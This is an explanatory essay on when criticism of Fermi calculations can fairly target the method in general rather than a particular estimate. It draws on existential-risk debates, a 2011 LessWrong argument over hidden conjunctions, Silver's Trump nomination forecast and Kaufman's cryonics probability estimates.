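# When is it fair to object to Fermi calculations in general, and when only to a particular one? Cases from debates about existential risk

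## Fermi calculations and the two ways of criticising them

A Fermi calculation estimates something unknown by splitting it into factors, guessing each one and combining the guesses, usually by multiplication. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first atomic bomb test in 1945, he dropped strips of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated from their movement that the explosion equalled about 10,000 tons of TNT. According to Plus Magazine, instruments measured 20,000 tons. Fermi's estimate still counts as a success, because the aim, according to the reasoning discussion site LessWrong, is to be right to within roughly an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

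People who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) rely on Fermi calculations because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a frequency. Some critics dispute a number in a particular calculation. Others object to the method itself, and its defenders usually reply that a critic should say which factor is wrong. Whether that is a good reply depends largely on what happens to errors when the factors are multiplied.

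### One estimate in numbers

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Fermi Estimates*, asked how many new passenger cars Americans buy in a year, and made his guesses before looking anything up. There are about 300 million Americans. Perhaps a third of them own a car. Perhaps a quarter of the owners bought theirs new in the past five years, so about a fifth of that quarter did so in the past year:

300,000,000 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 5,000,000

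The figure he then found for 2009 was about 5.5 million.

That was his second attempt. In the first he started from car dealerships, guessing 15 new cars sold per dealership per month, 12 months, 7.5 dealerships per town of at least 10,000 people, 300 such towns per county and 2,500 counties. The product is just over a billion cars a year, more than three for every American, and he rejected it immediately. A reader then traced the error to the number of towns, since 2,500 counties with 300 such towns each would give the United States at least 7.5 billion inhabitants. With one town per county instead of 300, the reader got about 3 million cars, a reasonable estimate. Muehlhauser had reached 300 by taking a middle value between an upper bound of 5,000 and a lower bound of 10, of which he was "pretty sure" but which was itself too high.

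### The same form for a probability

When the unknown is the chance that something will happen, the factors are probabilities. Suppose an event occurs only if A, B and C all occur. Then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. Ignoring those conditions can change the result considerably. Suppose a parent wonders whether snow will keep her from work tomorrow. She puts the chance of snow at 0.2, the chance that the school closes if it snows at 0.5, and the chance that she has to stay at home if it snows and the school closes at 0.8. The product is 0.08. If she instead uses the chance of each event on an arbitrary winter day, about 0.11 for a closed school and 0.1 for a day at home, she gets 0.2 × 0.11 × 0.1, or roughly 0.002. This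 is too low by a factor of almost 40 because it ignores that snow makes a closure more likely and a closure makes a day at home more likely.

The formula also covers only one way the outcome can happen. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post about forecasting methods, points out that it assumes the event happens if and only if all the listed steps happen. A parent who might also stay at home with a fever has to add that chance separately.

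### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Another of Muehlhauser's readers reported an attempt to guess the number of high schools in the United States by multiplying 50 states by 20 school districts per state and 10 high schools per district, which gave 10,000 schools. The real number is between 18,000 and 24,000. The calculation implied 1,000 districts when there are about 14,000, but ten schools per district was much too high, so the two mistakes nearly cancelled.

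How much the errors in a Fermi calculation cancel depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a calculation multiplies six factors, and the guess for each is typically wrong by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, so each guess adds an error of one step up or down, where a step is a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some go up and some go down, so they partly cancel. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* gives the rule that variances add for independent quantities. Six errors of one step each therefore typically add up to √6 steps, or about 2.45, which makes the result wrong by a factor of about 15 (3^2.45). If all six guesses err in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the result is wrong by a factor of 729 (3^6).

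Random errors here means independent errors. Systematic errors tend to run in the same direction, so they compound as one multiplies the factors. Real cases often lie in between, with errors that are correlated but not identical. The table shows how quickly the outcomes diverge, again with each guess typically wrong by a factor of 3.

| Number of factors | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of one half | All errors in the same direction |
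|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 150 | 729 |
| 10 | 32 | 3,500 | 59,049 |

The middle column shows that a partial lean is enough to cause most of the harm. The psychologist MacGregor also warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that splitting a quantity into factors for multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the factors. When the factors are probabilities, an estimate can overstate a true value of one half by at most a factor of 2, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can understate that value by any factor.

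Even with independent errors, the total error grows with the number of factors. One reader of *Fermi Estimates* suggested that splitting a problem into many pieces makes the answer more reliable because the errors average out. Another pointed out that, for a given error per factor, using as few factors as possible gives the best chance of landing within a factor of ten of the true value. Splitting helps only when it replaces one quantity the estimator knows little about with several they know more about.

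"These are all guesses" is a complaint about the method, since it is true of every Fermi calculation. If the guesses are independent, it shows only that the answer is imprecise, by a factor of about 15 in the six-factor case, and the estimator can admit this and give a range. Suppose the calculation puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in ten. If that is 15 times too high, the true chance is one in 150, which many people would still think worth acting on. If it is 729 times too high, the true chance is one in 7,290. To justify the lower figure, the critic needs a reason to believe that the errors lean the same way.

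### Three kinds of criticism

Someone making a specific criticism names a factor or step in one calculation and explains why it is wrong. For example, a reader noticed that the dealership estimate implied 7.5 billion Americans. The fault can also lie in how someone combines or interprets the numbers. In the same discussion, a commenter chose reasonable factors but misinterpreted the result. He estimated about 3 million airline flights and one crash a year, which gives a risk of roughly 3 in 10 million per flight. This matched a published figure for the risk of dying in a crash, but he concluded that he was off by a factor of a hundred because each crash kills about a hundred people. Someone pointed out that each safe flight also carries about a hundred people, so the hundreds cancel.

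A general objection is meant to count against every calculation made by the method, whatever its factors. "Multiply enough guesses and you can get any answer you like" is a general objection. Since it covers all Fermi calculations, one may test it on those whose answers are known. Muehlhauser promised in advance to publish all four of his examples, however badly they came out. Besides the cars, he estimated:

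- 6,000 deaths in passenger-jet crashes over twenty years, against about 14,600 by his own rough count from accident records
- $50 billion a year for New York State's spending on schools, against about $53 billion
- 250,000 recorded plays of a particular song on a music website, against about 2 million

His worst final answer was off by a factor of eight. This is some evidence against the general objection to Fermi calculations, although he made only four estimates and knew something about each subject. He could also see at once that a billion cars was absurd. Someone estimating the probability of human extinction has no such check, so a wrong answer may look sensible.

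An objection to a class falls between these, applying to all calculations of one kind but not to others. For example, someone might say that estimates about technologies that do not yet exist are unreliable because nobody has had the chance to learn from earlier mistakes about them. That objection would not apply to the car estimate.

Experiments support at least one objection to a whole class of Fermi calculations. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected that splitting a quantity into factors would improve accuracy only where the quantity was extreme and uncertain. They reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting helped on nine problems of that sort, but not on six others. This is a reason to doubt that the extra effort is worthwhile for ordinary quantities, but not for very large ones.

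It is unclear how well such results apply to existential risk. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found surprisingly little research on whether splitting a forecast into parts helps. The post adds that the studies the review describes, many of them on extrapolating from past figures, look quite unlike multiplying probabilities for a single event. One commenter objected that people who must split a question into parts also think about it for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra thought rather than the splitting. This evidence therefore gives little support to either a general objection to the method or a general defence of it.

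Another objection applies to a whole class of Fermi calculations, those that produce very small probabilities. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) reproduces the abstract of a paper on global catastrophic risks, which uses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. According to the paper, when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the expert's answer is one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is one in ten thousand. The flawed cases then add one in ten million to the probability of disaster, a hundred times the expert's figure. A critic can make this objection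 without identifying a wrong factor in the calculation. But it is this strong only when the estimate is tiny compared with the chance of a mistake, so it does very little to undermine an estimate of one in twenty.

### Evidence against a conclusion and evidence against its grounds

Philosophers have terms for distinguishing these kinds of attack. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* studies reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so someone who learns new information may have to withdraw the conclusion while still accepting every premise. Pollock called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds.

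A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a conclusion is false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, seeing a black swan gives them a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds for a conclusion do not support it. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement removes the reason to believe Herbert, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may be right by accident.

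The size of the American population is a rebutting defeater for the dealership estimate. It shows that a billion cars a year cannot be right, whatever the factors were, but it does not show where the mistake is. The specific criticism does, by rebutting one of the guesses behind the total. A county has about one such town, not 300, and anyone can put in the better number and multiply again. Much of the appeal of specific criticism is that it usually leaves behind a repaired estimate.

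A general objection, by contrast, is an undercutting defeater applied to many calculations at once, and it doesn't provide a new estimate. A critic who shows that a calculation of extinction risk is worthless has not shown that the risk is small. His audience is left with whatever they had other reasons to believe. People on both sides forget this, and treat the failure of a 10 per cent estimate as evidence that the risk is zero.

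Pollock's example also shows that a critic need not always name the bad factor. Simon can discredit Herbert without knowing anything about swans, but he has to know something about Herbert. Someone who objects to Fermi calculations in general must likewise know something that is true of all of them, including the accurate ones. The uncertainty of guesses is not enough, for the arithmetical reason already given. A tendency of estimators to err in the same direction on factor after factor would be enough, if somebody could establish it; commenters on LessWrong argued in 2011 over whether they had found one. If only some calculations show the tendency, the critic has an objection to a class and still has to show that the estimate in question belongs to it.

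Pollock notes that when an undercutting defeater is itself defeated, the original argument supports its conclusion again. If we learn that Simon has a grudge against Herbert and invented the charge, we again have reason to believe what Herbert says. Similarly, an estimator accused of a shared bias can answer without defending any individual factor, by showing that the bias does not affect his calculation or that he has already corrected for it.

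## The 2011 dispute on LessWrong over hidden conjunctions

On 27 February 2011 the LessWrong user multifoliaterose published a post about whether people who want to prevent human extinction should work on that goal directly, for example by giving to charities devoted to existential risk. After six months of going back and forth, multifoliaterose was still undecided and listed several reasons for hesitating. One reason, which concerned Fermi calculations, started an argument with another user, JGWeissman, about what a critic of such calculations has to show.

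### How the argument went

A conjunction is two or more events all happening, and its probability shrinks quickly as the probabilities of more events are multiplied together. In an example from multifoliaterose's post, n independent events that each have a probability of 0.1 all happen with a probability of 10^-n. multifoliaterose combined this with the conjunction fallacy, a mistake studied in psychology in which people judge a conjunction more probable than one of the events in it. If people overrate conjunctions, multifoliaterose argued, there is a strong possibility that they overestimate probabilities "exponentially" in Fermi calculations.

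Multifoliaterose was worried about Fermi calculations of risks from advanced technologies, such as artificial intelligence and engineered viruses, not about all Fermi calculations. The post praised a series in which Carl Shulman used Fermi calculations to assess political advocacy as a form of philanthropy, because Shulman relied much more heavily on data.

JGWeissman replied that people make Fermi calculations precisely to account for conjunctions correctly. Another user agreed, describing multiplication as the standard way to lower a conjunction's probability by the right amount. On this view, people commit the conjunction fallacy by failing to multiply, so it makes little sense to accuse those who do multiply of committing it.

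A third commenter suggested that a calculation can also come out too high because an estimator who wants a certain answer knows which direction helps for each factor and can lean that way every time. JGWeissman accepted that this would ruin a calculation, but would not accuse anyone of it without a specific reason to suspect it in that case.

Multifoliaterose answered JGWeissman differently, saying that an estimator sometimes overestimates the probability of a single factor because he doesn't notice that it is itself a conjunction. He treats this hidden conjunction as one event, although it requires several events to happen together. Multiplying the listed factors doesn't correct the error, because the missing events are not on the list.

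JGWeissman called this a completely separate argument that could not rescue the original one. JGWeissman argued that unless there is evidence that the overwhelming majority of Fermi calculations contain this mistake, critics should point to a specific event in a specific calculation whose probability is too high because the event is implicitly a conjunction. Otherwise they are attempting a "fully general counterargument against all Fermi calculations".

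Multifoliaterose denied attempting that, and added that most of the probabilities in Fermi calculations about existential risk are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. This made it hard to give an indisputable example. JGWeissman answered that, whatever the intention, Multifoliaterose had not cited a particular calculation or distinguished good ones from bad ones. That was true, but JGWeissman had not produced a calculation of an existential risk either, so they had no factor to examine.

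### What the experiments on conjunctions measured

The standard experiments on the conjunction fallacy come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one, participants read about Linda, a fictitious 31-year-old who was single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." The great majority ranked the second statement above the first, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

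Training in statistics did not remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman tested undergraduates with no background in statistics, graduate students with at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science with several advanced courses. They also used a second character, Bill, and varied whether participants saw the conjunction and its parts in the same list. In all twelve resulting comparisons, participants on average ranked the conjunction above its less likely part.

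They found the same pattern in estimates of quantities. They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. They asked 53 others the same question about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

These results do not support the argument in the original post, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants judged each conjunction as a whole and were not asked to estimate its parts and multiply. Suppose a participant had put the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 0.05, and the probability that she is an active feminist if she is a bank teller at 0.8. The product is 0.04. Whatever the second number was, the product would have been no higher than 0.05, because no probability exceeds 1. JGWeissman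 was therefore right that multiplication prevents this particular mistake.

The Linda experiments are much more relevant to hidden conjunctions than to explicit ones. An estimator who assigns one number to a compound event is doing what the participants did, without the safeguard of multiplying the probabilities of its parts. JGWeissman was right that multifoliaterose had changed the argument, but the new argument was better, and the experiments give it some support, though they did not support the old one.

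It is harder to say how much support the research gives. JGWeissman objected to the claim that people overrate conjunctions "systematically", and proposed that they do so when one event gives them a new reason to expect the other. In one of the forecasting questions, for example, a Soviet invasion of Poland was a reason to expect the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend diplomatic relations. JGWeissman predicted that the effect would vanish if the researchers instead paired the break in relations with major flooding in California.

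Later work partly supports JGWeissman's prediction. Costello and Watts (2016) cite a 1996 experiment in which the fallacy rate was as high as 85 per cent when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but as low as 10 per cent when both were unlikely. A break in relations and a major flood are both unlikely, so the low rate roughly fits the prediction, though the finding concerns how likely the events are, not whether one is a reason for the other. JGWeissman's explanation also fails for Linda, since being a feminist is no reason to think that someone works in a bank. The fallacy is real, but its frequency depends heavily on the events. Stories about catastrophes often join an unlikely event to consequences that seem likely once it has happened, which is closer to the combination that misled most people.

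A commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong page, pointed out that when someone gives a detailed scenario a higher probability than a less detailed one, the error may lie in either estimate. Tversky and Kahneman's own results include a case where it lay in the broader category. They gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words that either ended in "-ing" or had "n" as the sixth letter. Students listed an average of 6.4 words of the first kind but only 2.9 of the second. Every "-ing" word also has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second group had failed to think of words they knew. If people commit the fallacy because they underrate the simple event, their estimate of the compound event may be about right, whereas Multifoliaterose's argument depended on that estimate being too high.

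### A hidden conjunction in numbers

Suppose someone estimates the chance that an engineered virus destroys civilisation this century. They assign a probability of 0.1 that some group tries to release such a virus, 0.3 that it succeeds, 0.2 that no vaccine arrives in time, and 0.05 that civilisation then collapses. These numbers are invented for illustration, and each one after the first is conditional on the events before it. The product is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

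A critic says that "the group succeeds", which was assigned 0.3, is a hidden conjunction. The group has to recruit people with the right skills (0.5), those people have to make a virus that works (0.2), and the group has to escape discovery until the release (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.05. Replacing 0.3 with 0.05 lowers the estimate to 0.00005, or one in 20,000, a sixth of what it was.

The estimator can answer this specific criticism. He might say that 0.2 is too low for making the virus, or that he had these steps in mind when he guessed 0.3. He can also look for hidden conjunctions elsewhere. His factor of 0.2 for no vaccine arriving in time implies a 0.8 chance that one does. But scientists have to develop the vaccine (0.8), factories have to produce enough (0.7), and health services have to deliver it before the disease has spread too far (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.28, so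 the chance that no vaccine arrives in time is 0.72 instead of 0.2.

| Factor | Original guess | After splitting the group's success | After also splitting the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group tries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It succeeds | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No vaccine in time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Civilisation collapses | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Result** | **0.0003** | **0.00005** | **0.00018** |

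After both corrections the estimate is 40 per cent below the original. A hidden conjunction makes the risk look too high if it is in a step towards disaster, and too low if it is in a safeguard. Multifoliaterose's argument therefore works only if the overrated conjunctions are mostly in the steps towards disaster. Otherwise some of the mistakes cancel, and the estimate is not systematically wrong in the direction the post describes.

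The longer comment that sided with JGWeissman added that some important conclusions are disjunctive, meaning that they can come about in more than one way, like the parent's day at home. Here, civilisation might also collapse because a virus escapes from a laboratory by accident, a route that no row of the table covers. A critic who splits one route into more and more steps without adding the other routes can make almost anything look improbable, and critics in other debates have accused Fermi calculations of doing this.

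Multifoliaterose also applied the conjunction argument to the chance that an estimator's whole model of the future is right. Many educated people think it virtually impossible to predict the future more than a few decades ahead. One could express this doubt as a small probability that the model is correct and multiply the estimated risk by it. The post suggested that this probability may be much smaller than one would naively suppose. But treating the product as the total risk assumes that the risk is zero if the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 10 per cent risk and has a 1 per cent chance of being right. The product is 0.1 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent when the model is wrong, the total is about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the model is wrong.

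### The charge of a fully general counterargument

The phrase JGWeissman used comes from an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, published on 4 April 2007. Yudkowsky wrote about a man who had learned about biases in human judgement and readily found them in other people's predictions, but trusted a complicated and doubtful prediction of his own. Yudkowsky told him that skilful arguers can use their skill to protect what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

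A fully general counterargument is an objection that one can raise against any conclusion without examining the reasons for it. It is useless as a guide to the truth because it applies equally well to correct conclusions. In *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader argued that knowledge of biases is much easier to use this way than knowledge of mathematics. Some bias nearly always seems relevant to an opponent's view, and onlookers may believe an accusation of bias even if it is false.

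The original conjunction argument fits this description fairly well. "People overrate conjunctions, so your product is too high" applies to Muehlhauser's estimate of new car sales as much as to an estimate of extinction risk, but his estimate was slightly too low. Since the argument would have led us to reject an accurate calculation, we can't use it to decide which calculations to distrust.

Still, the man in Yudkowsky's story used his knowledge of biases only against views he disliked, whereas multifoliaterose questioned arguments for focusing on existential risk despite writing of leaning towards that view. Some objections also have merit even though they skip the individual factors, such as the objection to very small calculated probabilities. Dismissing every such objection as a "fully general counterargument" would protect bad calculations as well as good ones.

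### How much evidence the exception requires

JGWeissman's norm allows a critic to object to Fermi calculations in general, without giving a specific example, if the critic has evidence that the overwhelming majority of them contain hidden conjunctions. This exception is sensible, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

Suppose that some published estimates are ten times too high because of hidden conjunctions, that the rest are correct, and that a reader who sees an estimate of 10 per cent cannot tell which kind it is. If a tenth of such estimates are inflated, the reader should expect a risk of about 9.1 per cent. If half are inflated, the figure is 5.5 per cent, and if nine tenths are, it is 1.9 per cent. The right discount grows with the share of inflated estimates, so evidence that half of them contain the mistake would be enough to justify a correction. Even evidence that nine tenths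 of them do would not justify ignoring the estimates.

The norm also refers to Fermi calculations as a whole, but multifoliaterose was worried about those concerning future technologies. Evidence about that class would be enough to justify objecting to it, even if estimates of car sales were free of the problem. To collect this evidence, one could sample published calculations, have people who do not know the original numbers split each factor into its necessary events, and check how often the results fall and by how much. They would also have to split the safeguards, for the reason shown in the vaccine example. Neither side in the thread offered such evidence, so multifoliaterose was not entitled to the exception. But JGWeissman had no evidence that hidden conjunctions are rare either, so the thread leaves open how common they are.

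Slanting the estimates, deliberately or half-consciously, is different because the relevant evidence may be about the person making them. If someone raises each of six factors by half, the result is more than eleven times too high (1.5^6 is about 11.4), yet each factor may look reasonable, leaving a critic little to correct in any one of them. JGWeissman's condition for accusing someone of this, some particular reason for suspicion in the case at hand, is more suitable here than the norm about naming an event. The critic might show, for instance, that the same person's earlier guesses nearly always erred toward his preferred conclusion.

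### Factors that nobody can check

Multifoliaterose's last defence was that the factors are unfalsifiable, but that does not excuse a critic from giving an example. A critic can show that "the group succeeds" is a hidden conjunction by listing what success requires, without waiting for an attack. JGWeissman had asked for a specific example, and multifoliaterose explained why there could be no indisputable one, which nobody had asked for.

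If a factor is unfalsifiable, nobody can finally decide between 0.3 and 0.05. This is as much a problem for the estimator as for the critic, because the estimator cannot point to outcomes that support 0.3. He is also the one asking others to believe a number, so it is reasonable to expect him to say which events the factor covers and why he chose the value. If he cannot, others have little reason to change their beliefs. A separate dispute, over the probability of extinction from AI, arose about whether the lack of any test is enough by itself to reject such estimates.

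In another LessWrong discussion from the same period, a commenter complained of a recurring conversation in which someone lists probabilities for the parts of an argument, says when asked that they come from Bayesian calculations, and never shows any working. The post under discussion had called for the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, to publish a formula into which readers could put their own values. Such a formula makes it possible to follow JGWeissman's norm. If the estimator has published only a final probability, it is unfair to demand that the critic say which factor is wrong, because the critic has no factors to choose from.

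Multifoliaterose's contrast with Shulman's work could have supplied a different objection, that estimates of technological risk rest on very little data. That objection would have applied to a whole class of estimates and would not have depended on hidden conjunctions, but it was hard to say where the class ends. The post had treated asteroid strikes and runaway global warming as less speculative than the risks from new technologies. According to the longer comment, however, ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change already relies on projections of economic growth, technology and the risk of nuclear war over 90 years or more, and subjective estimates play a large part in it. Multifoliaterose conceded that global warming might have been a bad example.

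In the same reply, multifoliaterose retreated to the narrower claim that people reason so badly about small probabilities without strong data that they probably should not act on such an estimate unless somewhat independent arguments support the same action. This is advice about using a calculation, and someone could follow it without believing that any factor is too high.

Another commenter suggested that donors need only a crude lower bound on a project's chance of success. Suppose a donor guesses that a project has a one in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, but fears that hidden conjunctions have made this guess up to a hundred times too high. She can use one in 100,000 instead and see whether the project still compares well with others. She then has to defend the factor of a hundred. If a critic says it should be ten thousand, she and the critic can settle the disagreement only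 by listing the events that the project's success requires.

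## The dispute over multiplying stages: Trump's nomination, cryonics and AGI by 2043

In the 2011 thread, multifoliaterose feared that Fermi calculations make disasters look too likely, whereas in 2016 Yudkowsky argued that one common kind makes almost anything look too unlikely. In this kind, the estimator lists stages that must all happen for an outcome to occur, guesses a probability for each and multiplies the probabilities. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was a forecast about an American election.

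### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. In "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" he named the stages Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He thought Trump had at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives

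0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. The two remaining stages, at 50 per cent each, left him a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put it at 75 per cent. He won it. According to Business Insider's *Nate Silver*, Silver admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", apart from their early doubts about Jeb Bush.

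Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2 per cent was a bad estimate, since events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in fifty. The gap between Silver's 25 per cent for the last two stages and the markets' 75 per cent is more informative, although the markets could have been wrong too. If Silver was right about the first four stages and the markets about the last two, Trump's chance in August 2015 was 1/16 × 0.75, or about 4.7 per cent. That is more than twice Silver's figure, but Trump would still have been unlikely to win the nomination.

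Silver probably gave the last two stages the chances they seemed to have in August 2015, when Trump looked weak. But a Trump who reached them would already have won several states, and so would probably be a stronger candidate than he had looked. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 0.9, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and passes each with a probability of 0.45. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50 per cent. His chance of passing all six is

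0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.45^6 = 0.061

This is about 6 per cent, nearly four times what six stages at 50 per cent would give. If he passes four stages, the forecaster should think he is more likely to be strong than weak, and his chance of passing the last two is 59 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Both calculations use the same chance of passing the first stage, but the second also allows for what each success reveals about the candidate.

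Early success can also cause later success. The Princeton Election Consortium's blog post *Did data journalism lose* argues that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the Republican nomination rules to favour him.

### The faults Yudkowsky named

Yudkowsky explains the fallacy in three parts. Jeff Kaufman (2016), writing as jefftk, quotes them in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and then replies to them.

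According to Yudkowsky, the most important fault is multiplying probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages. He adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people who merely imagine that Trump has won four stages change their minds much less than people who watch him do it. Conditioning is also difficult because a forecaster who keeps being wrong should start to trust the people who were right, but may not understand their reasoning well enough to know what they would say about the next stage.

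The second fault is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen by another route. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but said he had often seen it elsewhere.

The third is that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If every stage is in fact very likely, guesses drawn towards the middle are all too low, and multiplying them compounds the error. Ten stages with a true probability of 95 per cent each multiply to 60 per cent, but an estimator who cautiously puts each at 80 per cent gets 11 per cent. The table shows the result for 6, 10 and 24 stages, as in the three calculations discussed in this section.

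| Probability given to each stage | 6 stages | 10 stages | 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 8% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |

A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages, even if he lets the reader choose the probabilities. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this, because they have learned to distrust anyone who is 90 per cent sure. Yet the markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance, which implied an average of about 87 per cent for each of the two remaining stages.

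The third fault doesn't always make the result too low. Someone who gives 20 per cent to a stage with a true probability of 1 per cent has also guessed too close to the middle, and his product will be too high. The same reluctance makes the total too high when the estimator adds up alternative routes to an outcome. Twenty separate routes with a true probability of 0.1 per cent each add up to 2 per cent, but someone unwilling to go below 1 per cent for any of them gets 20 per cent. The fallacy is therefore a danger mainly for long lists of steps that are each quite likely.

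Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up the method altogether. He said that he had never used it, that even Silver could not get away with it, and that it was "a doomed methodology".

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it had led people to dismiss calculations merely for having several stages. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so applying it to the right numbers cannot give a wrong answer. Byrnes agreed that treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly are real mistakes, but a critic who alleges either one has to find it in the particular calculation. The first two faults Yudkowsky lists are therefore specific criticisms that happen to apply often. Only the third could justify objecting to long chains as a class, and only if people really do guess too low at stage after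 stage.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman wanted to decide whether to sign up, at a cost of about $300 a year. People he knew from LessWrong put the chance of revival at one in two, while another acquaintance put it below one in a million, and neither had given him reasons. Kaufman reckoned that he would pay at most $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so the chance had to be at least 3 per cent for signing up to be worth the price. He then listed everything that could go wrong, from mistakes in the paperwork to a future society with no interest in reviving him.

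Kaufman replied to each accusation. He said he had used conditional probabilities and had noted this in a footnote that Yudkowsky might have missed. For example, his probability that his cryonics company would go out of business was the probability given that society had not collapsed. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and called this a good reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he had tried to do so, and thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

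He asked which alternative routes Yudkowsky had in mind. Doctors might revive the frozen body instead of scanning and simulating the brain, but he gave this a less than 0.1 per cent chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. Other suggestions, such as copies of him in other universes, seemed even less likely.

Kaufman agreed that estimators have to watch for guesses drawn towards the middle. Someone who gives 50 per cent to "we go to war", and 50 per cent each to war with Russia and war with China, is inconsistent unless he thinks any war would be with both at once. Kaufman's first model had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he corrected after a reader pointed it out. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold of one in 33 before building the model.

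A follow-up post, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), contains better evidence on the third fault than either man's argument. On a bus back from New York, Kaufman asked people from a LessWrong meetup to estimate the chance that each of 24 problems would prevent revival, assuming all the earlier steps had succeeded. Everyone settled on an answer before anyone shared theirs, so that they wouldn't influence one another. If the chance of getting past each problem were the same, the last column of the table shows what it would have to be to give the person's total.

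| Person | Chance of revival | Chance that freezing fails to preserve enough | Average chance of passing each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 65% | 0% | 98% |
| Jim | 20% | 35% | 94% |
| Mick | 11% | 15% | 91% |
| Julia | 4% | 60% | 88% |
| Ben | 2% | 33% | 85% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 0.07% | 95% | 74% |

Kelly went through 24 stages and still arrived at 65 per cent, and four of the six people ended above Kaufman's threshold, so a long list doesn't force everyone to a tiny number. But Kelly's result requires an average of 98 per cent per question, and an average of 90 per cent would give 8 per cent. Differences this small are hard to defend, so with 24 factors the answer depends a good deal on how comfortable a person is with saying "almost certainly".

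Splitting the question into stages did show where Kaufman disagreed with the others, which comparing only totals such as "one in two" and "one in a million" would not have done. He was far more pessimistic about whether freezing preserves enough of the brain, because a neuroscientist on LessWrong had explained why the damage to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, looked irreparable. Kaufman put the chance of failure at this stage at 95 per cent. If he had used Ben's 33 per cent instead, his total would have risen from one in 1,500 to about one in 110. His 95 per cent shows little sign of having been drawn towards the middle, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can dispute the neuroscience behind it.

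There need not be many stages either. Kaufman's spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, includes a list of seven obstacles by the LessWrong user jimrandomh, with no entry for "other". jimrandomh's probabilities of failure range from 5 to 30 per cent, which gives a 29 per cent chance of success.

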